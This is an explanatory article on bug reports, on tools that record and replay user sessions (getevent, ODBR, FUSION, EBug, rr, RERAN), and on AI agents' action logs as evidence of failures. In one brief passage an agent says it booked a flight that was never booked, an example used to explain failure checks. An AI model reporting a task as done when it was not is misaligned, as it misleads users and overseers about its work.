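# Recorded User Interactions as Bug Reports, and AI Agents' Action Logs as Evidence of Failures

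## What a bug report must tell a maintainer, and what reporters leave out

A bug report is a written account of a software failure. The reporter who files it is often an ordinary user of the program, and the maintainer who receives it looks after the code and decides what to do about the fault. Most projects keep their reports in an issue tracker, a database (usually public) in which every report has a number, a status and a comment thread. Firefox uses a tracker called Bugzilla, as the programming environment Eclipse did for many years, and many other projects use the issue pages on GitHub.

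A maintainer usually starts by trying to reproduce the failure on their own machine. Seeing it happen helps them find the cause, and if they can't reproduce it, they have no good way to check that a repair worked. The conventional parts of a bug report help them do this. The *Bug Writing Guidelines* for Mozilla's browser contain a model report about a crash on Mac computers. It lists the steps to reproduce, which are the starting conditions and ordered actions that make the failure appear. In this case, the steps are to open any web page, then hold down the mouse button and drag to the bottom of the window. The report then gives the observed behavior (the application crashed) and the expected behavior (the window should have scrolled and selected the text). It also includes a stack trace, the list of functions that the program was in the middle of running when it crashed. Some reporters also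 attach a test case, a small program or input file that triggers the failure on demand. Reports also give the version and environment. Bugzilla's *Filing a Bug* asks for the product, its version, the component that failed, the hardware and the operating system.

*Automatically Enhancing the Quality of Android App Bug Reports* (2026) worked out the full steps for 48 reports about phone apps. Counting each tap or long press separately, it found 599 steps, or about 12.5 per bug. Reporters seldom give that much detail. *Combining Language and App UI Analysis* (2025) sorts steps into those that match exactly one interaction in the app, those that could match several, those whose wording matches nothing in the app, and those that the reporter needed to mention but didn't. One of its examples is a report about an app for logging car mileage. The reporter wrote "Open Mileage Tracker" and then told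 the maintainer to go to the "Service Intervals" screen, but left out opening the three-dot menu that leads there, the kind of tap that people stop noticing when they use an app every day.

### What developers need and what reporters supply

The best-known evidence on this gap comes from a survey by Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues (2010), *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* They wrote to 872 developers and 1,354 reporters from the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. To reach experienced people, they chose developers with at least 50 bugs assigned to them and reporters who had filed at least 25 reports and had no bugs to fix themselves. Of the 2,226 people contacted, 466 answered.

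The questionnaire listed sixteen items that a report can contain. Developers ticked every item they had used when fixing bugs, and then at most three that had helped them most. Reporters ticked every item they had ever supplied, then the three hardest to supply, then the three they thought mattered most to developers. The team discarded a whole response if its answers contradicted each other, for example if a developer named stack traces as most helpful but had not ticked them as used. This removed 26 of 156 developer responses and 95 of 310 reporter responses, leaving 130 and 215.

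The pairing also yields a measure of importance for each item:

Importance = (developers who used the item and put it in their top three) ÷ (developers who used the item)

The team measured difficulty the same way, as the share of reporters who had supplied an item and counted it among the three hardest. *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, the 2008 conference paper by Bettenburg, Just and colleagues on the same survey, gives the percentages.

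| Item | Importance to developers | Difficulty for reporters | Reporters who think it matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce | 83% | 51% | 78% |
| Stack traces | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| Test cases | 51% | 75% | 43% |
| Observed behavior | 33% | 2% | 33% |
| Screenshots | 26% | 8% | 5% |
| Expected behavior | 22% | 3% | 22% |
| Code examples | 14% | 43% | 9% |

*Issue Tracking Ecosystems*, a 2025 guide, still recommends the ranking's first six items in the same order. The form's compulsory fields scored low (12% for version, 4% for operating system, 0% for hardware), though Zimmermann and colleagues warn that developers may still need them to understand or sort a report. They also found 205 Eclipse reports whose operating system someone later changed from Windows to Linux.

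The team compared the two groups using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how far two rankings of the same items agree. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The correlation between what developers use and what reporters provide was 0.321. Between what developers find most important and what reporters provide, it was −0.035, so reporters provided the most helpful items no more often than the others. Between what developers find important and what reporters *believe* is important, it was 0.839. With only sixteen items to rank, chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.321, so the difference between it and −0.035 means little. Chance is much less likely to produce 0.839, which indicates that reporters mostly know what developers want.

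The difficulty column suggests that reporters leave this information out because it is hard to provide. Test cases take programming skill and time, and stack traces are often in log files that the user has never opened. Steps to reproduce rank at the top of both lists, since developers want them most and nearly all these reporters had supplied them at some time, but their quality is a problem. Of the developers who had met errors in the steps, 79% placed them among the three problems that had delayed them most, and 74% said the same of incomplete information.

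The survey probably makes the average report look more complete than it is. It asked veterans what they had ever provided rather than counting what each report contained, and the respondents were volunteers who may care about bug reports more than most. The paper does not extend its results to closed-source software. *Why are Some Bugs Non-Reproducible?* (Rahman, Khomh and Castelluccio, 2021) cites a less favorable count of actual reports from earlier work, in which about 49% contained no steps to reproduce and 65% did not describe the expected behavior.

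Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that reporters lack tools more than they lack knowledge. They recommended building capture and replay tools into bug trackers, to record what the user did and run it again on the developer's side. One reporter had already asked for a tracker in the interface that could list the actions leading up to a problem, and another wished "to report bugs more like recording a macro". Replay could also help developers, several of whom admitted to putting off any bug that needed a long setup to reproduce. Zimmermann and colleagues thought the capture tools of the time still needed to be easier to use and to scale better.

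### Agents as readers and as subjects of bug reports

An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions through tools and reading their results. Agents now read bug reports and try to repair the code, and what helps them seems to differ from what helps people. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 441 real bug reports, three times with each of three models. The odds of a successful repair were 3.97 times as high when the report suggested a fix in code, and 3.16 times as high when it suggested one in words. For steps to reproduce, the ratio was 1.89, but the interval ran from 0.70 to 5.12, so it is unclear whether they helped. The researchers then took 65 reports that contained every kind of information and deleted one kind at a time. Removing the suggested fixes cut the odds of success by 35%, while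 removing the steps and the expected behavior together made no significant difference.

This is weaker evidence against steps to reproduce than it looks. Every issue in that benchmark had a human fix and tests to judge the agent's patch, so someone had already identified the failure before the agent started. A maintainer with a new report still has to identify it, and only 8.6% of the 441 reports contained the right fix in code.

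AI agents also fail, and their users report the failures in issue trackers. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) counts 14,804 issues in the public tracker of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 7,988 in that of Google's Gemini CLI. Not all of these issues are bugs, and maintainers have to read them to find out which are.

For AI agents, much of the recording already exists. The software around the model, called a harness, assembles the model's prompts, runs its tools and keeps its log. Every instruction to the model and every tool call from it passes through the harness, so the harness can save them all. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes one setup that stores, among other things, the complete text assembled before each call to the model, so that a researcher can inspect what the agent was given at each step.

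A trace is a time-ordered machine record of the events in one session or run. Any program can produce a trace, such as a log of a user's mouse clicks. A trajectory is an agent's trace, with its instructions, model outputs, tool calls and tool results in order. Usage varies, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. Record and replay means capturing the inputs of a run and feeding them back later to repeat it.

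A replay is of little use without a failure check (testers call it an oracle), which is a test or rule that decides whether a run shows the failure. For the Mac crash, the check is simply whether the browser is still running. Agents' failures are often harder to detect. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends its run by saying that it has booked a flight. The check must look for the reservation in the airline's database, because a check of only the agent's closing message would pass a run that booked nothing.

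### Three things that "reproducible" can mean

A maintainer who asks for a reproducible report, or an engineer who calls an agent's run reproducible, may be referring to any of three properties.

- A record is *readable* if a person can follow from it what happened.
- It is *playable* if software can feed it back into the program and get through the recorded part without a mismatch.
- A failure is *repeatable* if it happens again, according to the failure check, when somebody sets up the same conditions.

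In practice, a report can have one without the other. Zimmermann and colleagues mention an Eclipse report that won a "Best of Bugzilla" award. Its author filmed the complicated steps and added notes at the important moments, which made them easy for anyone to follow, but no program could execute the film. The Mac crash report had no recording, only two written steps that were supposed to crash the browser every time.

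A record can also replay without error and still not reproduce the failure. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 536 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together on web tasks. Its tool had saved every answer from the models and the tools they used. To replay a run, it restarted the system, supplied the saved answers up to a chosen point while checking each request against the record, and then let the run continue live. A request that did not match the record would have ended the replay. Each run was attempted three times, and the same failure came back in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when the tasks were restarted without the record. The failure came back in all three attempts for 52.43% of runs with the record and 41.42% without it. The record helped, but a failure that depends on what the models do after the saved part ends can still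 vanish. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, calls running a task again "a new experiment, not a reproduction."

Conventional software has the same problem on a smaller scale. Mozilla's *Bug report writing guidelines* distinguish bugs that can be reproduced with precise steps, bugs that occur only occasionally, and bugs that the reporter cannot reproduce, and ask for extra information about the last two. Rahman and colleagues examined 576 reports that Firefox and Eclipse developers had closed as "works for me", meaning that they could not reproduce the failure. Missing information accounted for about 8% of them. Intermittent failures accounted for 14% overall and 26% in Firefox, and the largest group, about 29%, were duplicates of bugs that had probably been fixed already. But when the researchers showed their list of causes to 13 professional developers, missing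 information drew the most agreement, at about 92%. Developers may overestimate how often incomplete reports are to blame. A perfect recording would have supplied the missing information in the 8%, and perhaps helped with some of the intermittent failures, but it cannot help developers reproduce a bug that is no longer in the current version.

When an agent fails, the maintainer usually has a log that can be read with patience. Whether the maintainer can replay it depends on how much the harness saved. Reproducing the failure is harder because the model can answer differently next time, and websites, files and databases may have changed. The questions are how far an agent's log can help a maintainer reproduce a failure, and how useful the log is as evidence when the failure does not recur or the log is incomplete or false.

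## How a user's actions are recorded and turned into a report

When somebody taps a button in a phone app, the touchscreen reports a position, the operating system passes it to the app, and the app finds which button is there and runs the code behind it. A recorder can capture the tap at any of these stages. A recorder that stores raw positions works with any app, but somebody has to interpret the positions afterwards. If a developer builds the recorder into the app, it can store what the tap did.

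An invented example shows the difference. An app for registering visitors has a form with two fields, Name and Phone. The user taps Name, types "Ana", and turns the device sideways before filling in Phone, and the app crashes. The log lines below are also invented, though some follow the format of a real tool.

### Where a recorder can capture the actions

The lowest layer is the stream of events from the touchscreen itself. Android has a tool that prints this stream, and in the format given in the Android Open Source Project's *getevent tool*, the tap on the Name field would look like this:

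```
[ 5012.104210] EV_ABS  ABS_MT_TRACKING_ID  0000002a
[ 5012.104210] EV_ABS  ABS_MT_POSITION_X   00000168
[ 5012.104210] EV_ABS  ABS_MT_POSITION_Y   000001e0
[ 5012.104241] EV_SYN  SYN_REPORT          00000000
[ 5012.181877] EV_ABS  ABS_MT_TRACKING_ID  ffffffff
[ 5012.181877] EV_SYN  SYN_REPORT          00000000
```

The number in brackets is a time in seconds. The hexadecimal values 168 and 1e0 are 360 and 480 in decimal, so the finger landed 360 units across and 480 down. It lifted about 78 milliseconds later. Typing "Ana" on the on-screen keyboard adds more taps of the same kind, but the trace contains neither the word "Ana" nor the form. The rotation is missing too, because a touchscreen senses only fingers. Mahmud, De Silva and colleagues (2023), in *On Using GUI Interaction Data to Improve Text Retrieval-based Bug Localization*, had to drop a real bug from their collection because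 getevent could not record a rotation.

Raw capture needs no change to the app, but Android restricts access to the stream. Moran, Bonett and colleagues (2018), in *On-Device Bug Reporting for Android Applications*, built a recorder called ODBR that runs on the phone without a connected computer. It needs a rooted phone, meaning one whose owner has unlocked administrator access, and few ordinary users have one. ODBR also samples the phone's sensors. The accelerometer would register the turn, since gravity shifts from one axis to another:

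```
5019.40  accelerometer  x=0.2  y=9.7  z=0.8
5020.10  accelerometer  x=9.6  y=0.3  z=1.1
```

The next layer ties each event to an element of the interface, such as a button or a text field. At every new action, ODBR takes a screenshot and saves a list of the elements on the screen with their positions. It then looks up the coordinates of the tap in that list. For the visitor form, an element-level trace could be as short as this:

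```
1  tap     name_field (text field)    screen: VisitorForm
2  type    "Ana" into name_field
3  rotate  to landscape
```

A recorder that only translates touches would stop after the second line, because the third needs a separate marker for changes in the phone's state. *CrashScope* (2018), which describes an automated testing tool for Android, includes such markers in its scripts, for example one for switching Wi-Fi off. Its scripts also tap the center of each element, which works for most bugs. But a trace that keeps only the element loses the finger's exact position, so ODBR also keeps the raw events to allow precise replay. Element-level capture also requires the extra work of reading the whole screen at each action.

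A recorder can also sit inside the application and copy the messages that its parts send to each other. Herbold, Grabowski and colleagues, in *Improved Bug Reporting and Reproduction through Non-intrusive GUI Usage Monitoring*, did this for Windows programs. In Windows, a click on a button produces one message for the press and one for the release, and the button then sends a command message to the window that contains it. If the visitor form were a Windows program on a tablet, part of the log might be:

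```
<msg type="513"> <param name="window.hwnd" value="40112"/> </msg>
<msg type="514"> <param name="window.hwnd" value="40112"/> </msg>
<msg type="256"> <param name="window.hwnd" value="40112"/>
                 <param name="key" value="65"/> </msg>
<msg type="126"> <param name="width" value="1280"/>
                 <param name="height" value="720"/> </msg>
```

The first two messages are the press and release on the Name field, and the third is the "A" of "Ana". Windows sends the last message when the display dimensions change. The number 40112 identifies the field only during this run, so the recorder also logs the creation of each element, with its name and type, to let a later run find the same element.

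Command messages can carry information that the click lacks. The icons on a Windows toolbar have no identifiers, so a click on one gives only a position on the toolbar, but the command that follows identifies the action.

Logging every message can produce too much data. When Herbold and colleagues did this in a small test program, two clicks produced 13 MB of data and the program became too slow to use. They then kept only messages about user input, commands, and changes to the interface elements, which cut the log to 10 KB. A filter like this can also remove evidence of the bug, so in the rotation example it would have to keep the display message.

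Herbold and colleagues added the recorder to MarWin, an industrial measuring program with more than two million lines of code, by changing only 27 lines. In a test with 64 user actions, it recorded 506 of 20,221 messages and used about 21 milliseconds per action. A follow-up, *Deployable Capture/Replay Supported by Internal Messages* (2012), found that the method was also easy to integrate into three software projects. But each program's developers have to add the recorder themselves, and a phone app or a web page needs a different mechanism.

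On the web, the owner of a site can record visitors by adding a script to its pages, and the visitors install nothing. According to *Exposed* (2025), a study of online privacy, these session-recording scripts collect mouse movements, scrolling and form input, often in real time, and the site's owner can play the session back. For a web version of the form, the record might contain:

```
1.84 s  focus   #name
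3.12 s  input   #name  "Ana"
6.01 s  resize  1280 x 720
```

The record includes phone rotation because turning the phone resizes the browser window, which triggers an event in the page. The record leaves out anything that happens outside the page, such as a tap on the browser's menu or a phone call that interrupts the user.

A screen video has no log lines at all. Somebody watching one would see roughly this:

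```
0:02  cursor in Name, keyboard opens
0:05  Name contains "Ana", Phone is empty
0:08  picture turns sideways
0:09  app disappears, home screen
```

Most phones can record their screens without extra software, and anyone watching the video would notice the rotation and the half-filled form. But the video doesn't show taps unless the phone draws a mark under the finger, and no program can replay the actions until a person or a tool has worked them out from the video. Moran and colleagues knew of several commercial services that collected videos, screenshots and device logs for Android developers, but as far as they could tell, none captured input precisely enough to replay.

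*Bug Whispering* (2025) uses spoken reports instead. The user taps the screen three times and describes the problem aloud, and the tool bundles the audio with a screenshot, the device model, and the app and operating system versions. In the example, the user could mention turning the phone if they realized it mattered.

### From a raw trace to a structured report

A single tap took six lines in the raw trace above, so a maintainer needs software to group the lines into actions and match each action to an element. ODBR does this on the reporter's phone. The reporter presses record and reproduces the bug. When the touches stop for a while, ODBR prompts the reporter to say whether the report is finished, then to enter a title and the expected and actual behavior. The reporter can check the screenshots and replay the touches before sending anything. A server turns the report into a web page with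 screenshots and descriptions of the steps, along with a script that the maintainer can download and run.

Mahmud, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LadyBug*, connect recording to GitHub. LadyBug is a bot that reads new issues in a project's tracker and posts replies. It comes with a desktop application that contains a recorder and a replayer, and the process has four steps:

1. A developer opens the app on an emulator (a simulated phone), starts the recorder, follows the written steps in the bug report until the bug appears, and stops the recorder. This produces a getevent trace and a video.
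2. The replayer runs the trace on the device again. During this second run, it reads the details of each element that the developer touched.
3. The replayer writes these details to a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data.
4. The developer attaches the file to a GitHub issue. The bot replies with a list of the source files most likely to contain the bug.

Since the element data comes from the second run, it depends on the replay working, and replay often fails. For the visitor form, the getevent trace has no rotation in it, so the replayer would fill in the name and finish with the app still running. The exported file would contain something like this:

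```
{"screen": "VisitorFormActivity", "action": "tap",  "element": "name_field"}
{"screen": "VisitorFormActivity", "action": "type", "element": "name_field"}
```

A maintainer could not reproduce the crash from these lines, but the lines do identify the right screen, which may be enough to find the faulty file.

Another limit of LadyBug is that a developer makes the recording after reproducing the bug from the written report. The tool therefore helps with finding the cause, but it doesn't help a maintainer who is stuck on a report with missing steps. ODBR is closer to what Zimmermann and colleagues had in mind when they recommended capture tools for reporters.

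### Guided entry

All of these recorders have to be running when the failure happens. With guided entry, the reporter instead enters the steps afterwards, and the system helps with the details. *Auto-completing Bug Reports for Android Applications* (Moran, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2015) describes FUSION, the best-known system of this kind, which was built for Android apps.

Before the developers release a version of the app, FUSION analyzes the app's code to list the interface elements. It then runs the app and taps everything it can reach, saving screenshots and recording which tap leads to which screen. The reporter later fills in a web form. For each step, they pick an action from one menu (tap, long tap, type or swipe) and an element from a second. FUSION tracks which screens the earlier steps could have led to, and the second menu mostly lists elements from those screens. The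 reporter confirms the choice by picking a screenshot. If the element isn't in the menu, they choose "Not in this list..." and describe it themselves.

The visitor-form report would start with tapping Name and typing "Ana". Rotation is not among the four actions, so the reporter would have to mention it in the free-text box beside a step.

Moran and colleagues tested FUSION in two studies. In the first, eight students watched short videos of 15 real bugs, reproduced each bug, and reported it. Four of them used FUSION and four used Google Code Issue Tracker, an ordinary tracker with text fields. In the second, 20 graduate students tried to reproduce the bugs on a tablet from these reports, with ten minutes for each. Two people tried each report, which made 120 attempts for each system. With FUSION's reports, 13 attempts failed, compared with 23 for the ordinary tracker. Most of the difference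 came from reports by inexperienced students, which led to 8 failures with FUSION and 15 with the ordinary tracker.

This extra detail took time to enter. The two inexperienced students who used FUSION averaged about 11 and 5 minutes per report, while the two who used the ordinary tracker each averaged less than 2 minutes. The people reproducing the bugs also slightly preferred the ordinary tracker's reports, and some found FUSION's too detailed. FUSION suggested every step in only 11 of its 60 reports. Each system had four reporters, so some of the difference may be due to who wrote the reports.

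*Enhancing Mobile App Bug Reporting via Real-time Understanding of Reproduction Steps* (Fazzini, Moran and colleagues, 2022) describes EBug, a system meant to keep bug reports detailed while making them easier to write. The reporter types ordinary sentences. EBug picks out the action and the element in each one, matches them to a map of the app's screens, and highlights the steps it could match. It also suggests how to finish a sentence and what the next step might be, using a statistical model of which actions tend to follow which. The researchers trained the model on 152 traces that nine people had recorded while using the apps normally. EBug's map includes screen rotation as a possible action, so EBug could in principle match the missing step in the example, although one participant complained that controls for changing the orientation weren't accessible.

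Ten computer science students each reported five failures with EBug and five with FUSION, again after watching videos. Ten professional developers from different companies then tried to reproduce the failures, using these reports and the original ones from the apps' trackers.

| | EBug | FUSION | Original reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced within ten minutes | 37 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 15 of 20 |
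| Average time to write a report | 6 min 18 s | 9 min 8 s | – |
| Average time to reproduce, when successful | 2 min 26 s | 3 min 46 s | 3 min 5 s |

Reporters wrote reports 31% faster with EBug than with FUSION. The difference of five reproduced failures in 40 attempts is less certain, since it could easily be chance. Reporters accepted 185 of the 278 elements that EBug suggested, but accepted only 46 of its 209 whole-step suggestions unchanged.

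All three EBug reports that developers could not reproduce had missing steps. In one of them, EBug had marked every step as valid because the two missing steps belonged to screens that the report already mentioned. The tool can check whether a sequence of steps is possible in the app, but not whether it matches what the user did. In both studies, the reporters had just watched a video of the failure, so neither study tested how well people remember their own steps. A user who rotated their phone without thinking may never enter that step, whatever the form suggests.

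Recorded traces can also improve bug reports that people have already written. The tool in *Automatically Enhancing the Quality of Android App Bug Reports* merges traces from testing and normal use into a map of the app, then gives the relevant part to a language model that rewrites the report. The tool doesn't need a recording of the exact path to the bug, but the map must cover the feature that contains it. In the study, the maps covered 52.6% of the apps' screens on average. If the feature is missing from the map, the tool can use only what the reporter wrote.

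### What the recorded data adds for the maintainer

After seeing a bug, a maintainer still has to find the code that causes it. Search tools can rank the project's source files by their similarity to the text of the report, but this works badly when users and programmers use different words. Mahmud and colleagues describe a bug in the note-taking app Markor, where the dialog for creating a file forgets the file type that the user last chose. A search tool ranked the faulty file, *NewFileDialog.java*, 35th, even though the phone's data about the screen included the open window's name, NewFileDialog.

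Their 2023 study tested how much this kind of data helps, using 80 bug reports from 39 Android apps. For each bug, they had a recording that reproduced it, with screenshots and element data. They took four ranking methods and added the data in several ways. They could remove files with no link to the recorded screens, move linked files to the top, or change the query by adding names from the interface or replacing the report's text with them. The main measure was:

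Hits@10 = (reports with at least one faulty file in the top ten) ÷ (all reports)

The table gives the number of reports, out of 80, that had a faulty file in the top ten.

| Ranking method | Report text only | Best setting with recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| BugLocator | 57 | 67 |
| SentenceBERT | 58 | 67 |
| UniXCoder | 56 | 64 |
| Lucene | 64 | 72 |

These are relative gains of 12.5% to 18%. However, the researchers tried 2,628 settings, and only 1,080 improved on the text alone. The best of so many will look good partly by luck, especially since the researchers picked it using the same 80 reports. Two results are more convincing. Moving files linked to the recorded screens to the top helped in nearly every setting, and one setting brought seven or eight more bugs into the top ten for every ranking method without pushing any out. Replacing the report's text with names from the interface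 rarely helped, so the recording works best as an addition to the written description.

Mahmud and colleagues evaluated LadyBug on the same 80 reports. Hits@10 rose from 0.68 to 0.81, and the share of reports with a faulty file ranked first rose from 0.20 to 0.30. These results confirm that the bot does what the earlier study described, but they add no evidence about other apps. Neither evaluation measured whether maintainers fixed bugs faster.

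The 80 reports also exclude many bugs that are hard to record. In the second round of collection, the researchers started with 90 suitable bugs and gave up on 30. They could not reproduce some, others needed a login that the replay could not get past, and others involved rotations or fast swipes. The visitor-form crash would probably have been excluded too.

### Privacy

A recorder collects everything the user does while it is running, most of which is unrelated to the bug. In the example, it stores a visitor's name. Even the raw trace can reveal what the user typed, including passwords, because anyone who knows the layout of the on-screen keyboard can turn the tap positions back into letters.

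The best evidence of what this leads to comes from session recording on websites. *Every Keystroke You Make* (2025) reviews earlier measurements. In one, recording scripts collected passwords on more than 50 websites. In another, scripts from Hotjar, Yandex and FullStory collected email addresses, phone numbers and chats on hospital websites. Some providers try to remove sensitive data, but mistakes by them and by the websites' developers have let it through. One group of researchers concluded that the recording went beyond what was needed to improve the website, and that users had neither known about it nor agreed to it.

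Consent is simpler when the user presses a record button and reviews the result before sending it, as with ODBR. A recorder that runs all the time needs other protections. Herbold and colleagues' recorder captures only activity in the program it belongs to, has an off switch, and deletes data after a set period, such as a day. Each of these protections makes debugging harder. If the cause of a failure is older than the set period, the log no longer contains it. If a cautious user turns recording on only after a failure, they have to reproduce it.

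The other common protection is masking, which replaces personal data in the record with something harmless. *Privacy-Preserving Script Sharing in GUI-based Programming-by-Demonstration Systems* (2020) deals with a similar problem in scripts that people record on their phones and share with strangers. Its masking was meant to find personal data without asking people to tag it, keep that data on the phone, and leave the script as readable and functional as possible.

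For a bug report, the last requirement is the hardest, because the masked value may be what triggered the bug. In the FUSION study, for example, the app Olam crashes when the user searches for a word with an apostrophe. Masking the word with asterisks removes the apostrophe, but keeping punctuation would preserve the bug. Another app in the study, Car Report, displays wrong information when the user enters the same value twice in a row. Replacing each value with a random one makes the two values different, but always using the same substitute for a given value would preserve the bug. The crash in the visitor form doesn't depend on which name is entered, but if the masking tool blanks the field, the form is empty instead of half filled, and the crash may not happen.

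One way to deal with this would be to replay the masked trace on the user's phone before sending it. If the failure still occurs, the maintainer doesn't need the original values. If the failure disappears, one of those values probably matters, and the user can decide whether to share it. The phone could run this check automatically only for failures it can detect, such as crashes.

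## How recorded sessions are replayed and how often it works

Replay is possible because computers are mostly deterministic: a program that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs does the same thing again. If S₀ is the starting state, iₖ is the k-th input and f is the program, each new state depends only on the previous state and the next input:

Sₖ = f(Sₖ₋₁, iₖ)

Restoring the starting state S₀ and feeding in the same inputs in the same order reproduces the same sequence of states, including the one in which the program fails. If one input is missing or different, every later state may differ.

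The starting state includes the program's version, settings and stored data. The inputs include much more than taps and typing:

- The time. A calendar app may fail only on the last day of a month.
- Random numbers. A card game shuffles the deck differently in each run.
- Network replies. A server can return different data next time, or return the same data more slowly.
- Thread order. A program can run several sequences of instructions, called threads, at the same time. If two threads change the same value, the result can depend on which one gets there first.
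- Sensors. A phone app may read the GPS, camera, microphone or accelerometer.

### Recording everything that enters a program

A tool called rr records all of these inputs for ordinary Linux programs. Mozilla started the project to catch Firefox test failures that occurred only rarely, as O'Callahan, Huey and colleagues explain in *To Catch a Failure*. The design is described by O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*. It works on a process, which is a running program with its own memory, or on a group of processes:

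1. A program gets files, network data and the time through system calls, which are requests to the operating system. Each time the program makes one, rr saves the result, including any change to the program's memory.
2. rr runs only one thread at a time and saves the exact point of each switch between threads. To find that point again, it uses a counter in the processor that goes up at each conditional branch (a place where the program can take one of two paths). It also compares the values in the processor's registers.
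3. During replay, the program executes its own code again. When it reaches a system call, rr skips the call and copies the saved result into memory. The program doesn't open any files or contact any servers.

A few processor instructions, such as the one that reads the processor's clock, can also give a different result each time. rr intercepts or disables the ones it is programmed to handle. Once rr has recorded a rare failure, a developer can replay the recording and see the failure every time.

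Recording a program with rr slows it down. A set of Firefox tests took 1.49 times as long as usual to record and 1.01 times as long to replay. Three other workloads took between 1.49 and 1.79 times as long to record. A job that compiled software in eight parallel streams took 7.85 times as long, partly because rr does not run work in parallel. Restricting the job to one processor core, without rr, made it take 3.36 times as long. The job also started 2,430 processes, most of them short-lived, and rr's faster method of saving system calls starts only after a process has made at least 80 of them. The Firefox tests produced less than 1 MB of compressed data per second, so storage was not a problem.

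The 2017 version needed Linux and a recent Intel processor, and O'Callahan and colleagues failed to make it work on ARM processors, the kind in most phones. It also can't capture bugs that depend on how several processor cores order their memory accesses. More fundamentally, it can replay only the exact program that was recorded. A repaired program runs different instructions and may make system calls whose results aren't in the recording, so a developer can use the recording to find the cause of a bug but not to test the fix.

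O'Callahan and colleagues describe the general method as drawing a boundary around part of the computer and recording everything that crosses it. In rr, the boundary lies between the program and the operating system. *R2*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, puts it at selected functions that the application calls. The tool logs each function's result and returns it during replay instead of running the function.

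The interface recorders in the previous section save only the user's input. During replay, they send the recorded taps to a live app, which reads the current time, contacts the current server and runs its threads in a new order. This reproduces the failure when it depends only on the taps and the starting state. It also lets a maintainer replay the session on a repaired version of the app, which rr does not allow.

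*Versatile yet lightweight record-and-replay for android* (Hu, Azim and Neamtiu, 2015) describes VALERA, a phone recorder that captures taps as well as sensor and network input, the order of events inside the app, and messages between apps. In tests on 50 popular apps, Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1% for recording or replay.

### How four Android tools performed on real bugs

The most detailed evidence on interface replay comes from Song, Mansur and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Mimic Me?* They tested four Android tools:

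- RERAN reads the raw touchscreen events with getevent and writes them back to the device during replay. Gomez, Neamtiu and colleagues (2013), who introduced it in *RERAN*, wanted to preserve complex gestures and the precise timing between inputs.
- ReplayKit, an industrial tool, also records and replays touchscreen events.
- SARA inserts code into the running app to find out which element each touch reached. This is meant to let it replay the session on a different phone.
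- V2S works from a screen video in which the phone marks each touch. It uses machine learning to recognize the touches and turns them into a script.

The researchers collected 34 ordinary scenarios, such as creating a post or searching the web, along with 90 non-crashing failures and 31 crashes from real apps. They first carried out each case by hand, then tried up to three times to record it with each tool. They replayed each successful recording five times because the same recording could work in one replay and fail in the next. The table shows how many cases each tool could not reliably record and replay.

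| Tool | Ordinary scenarios (34) | Non-crashing failures (90) | Crashes (31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RERAN | 2 | 25 | 11 |
| ReplayKit | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| SARA | 12 | 54 | 18 |
| V2S | 9 | 45 | 16 |
| All four tools | 23 of 136 (17%) | 137 of 360 (38%) | 54 of 124 (44%) |

The percentages are calculated over every pairing of a tool with a case, so they average good and bad tools together. A developer who used only ReplayKit would have failed to reproduce 14% of the non-crashing failures and 29% of the crashes.

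The comparison between tools is not quite fair, though. A different person operated each tool, and the people using RERAN and SARA performed an action about every 0.5 seconds, while the other two performed one about every 2 seconds. Speed matters because a replayed tap can arrive before the screen has finished loading. The tap then does nothing or hits the wrong element, and all the later taps land on the wrong screen. A recorder can also miss taps that come too quickly. Of the 164 combinations that failed during replay, 92 failed because of a click.

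To check the effect of speed, Song and colleagues repeated three failed RERAN cases and three failed SARA cases at the slower pace. All three RERAN cases and two of the SARA cases worked. The third SARA case got past the click but failed at a screen rotation. When they repeated three successful ReplayKit cases at the faster pace, only one still worked. Nine cases are too few to correct the table, but they make it doubtful that ReplayKit is better than RERAN.

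The second cause was that the tools didn't support some actions. ReplayKit could not correctly replay a long tap or open the camera, and both ReplayKit and SARA often failed to rotate the screen. Either tool would have trouble replaying the crash in the visitor form from the previous section, which happens when the user turns the phone.

The third cause was Android's getevent tool, which writes events to its log in batches. If a recording stops before the last batch is full, the final actions are lost. This happened to RERAN in nine of the non-crashing failures. The loss is especially harmful in a bug report, where the last action often triggers the failure. Song and colleagues suggest adding extra actions at the end of a recording so that the important ones are written to the log.

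SARA collects so much information about the app that recording can stall and time out. It could not record 41 of the 155 cases, 27 of them because of errors in the software it uses to insert its code. V2S has trouble detecting Android's white touch mark on a white background, and it sometimes fails to distinguish a tap from a long tap.

### Why sessions with bugs replay worse

The videos for V2S averaged about 20 seconds for ordinary scenarios and about 40 seconds for failures and crashes. A longer session has more steps that can go wrong. If each action replays correctly with probability p, independently of the others, a session of n actions replays correctly with probability pⁿ, so doubling the number of actions squares the probability of success.

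V2S succeeded on 25 of 34 scenarios, or 74%. Squaring this gives a rough estimate of 54% for sessions twice as long, so about 46% of them should fail. V2S failed to replay 50% of the non-crashing failures and 52% of the crashes, so length alone could explain most of the difference for this tool.

It can't explain the results for ReplayKit, which replayed every scenario. Of ReplayKit's 22 unsuccessful cases, 13 failed at a long tap and 6 at a screen rotation, but no tool failed at either action in any scenario. Bugs often remain in parts of an app that developers rarely test, and users may reach those parts through less common actions. A replay tool tested only on ordinary use can therefore seem much more reliable than it is at replaying bug reports.

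Bugs can also make an app harder to record. SARA could not finish recording eight non-crashing failures and four crashes because the app crashed as soon as recording began.

### Why a random seed is not a record

Sessions run by some automated testers seem simpler to repeat. Monkey, a tool from Google, sends random taps and gestures to an app until something breaks. It generates them from a number called a seed, and the same seed should produce the same sequence. A developer who knows a crashed run's seed could repeat the run without recording anything.

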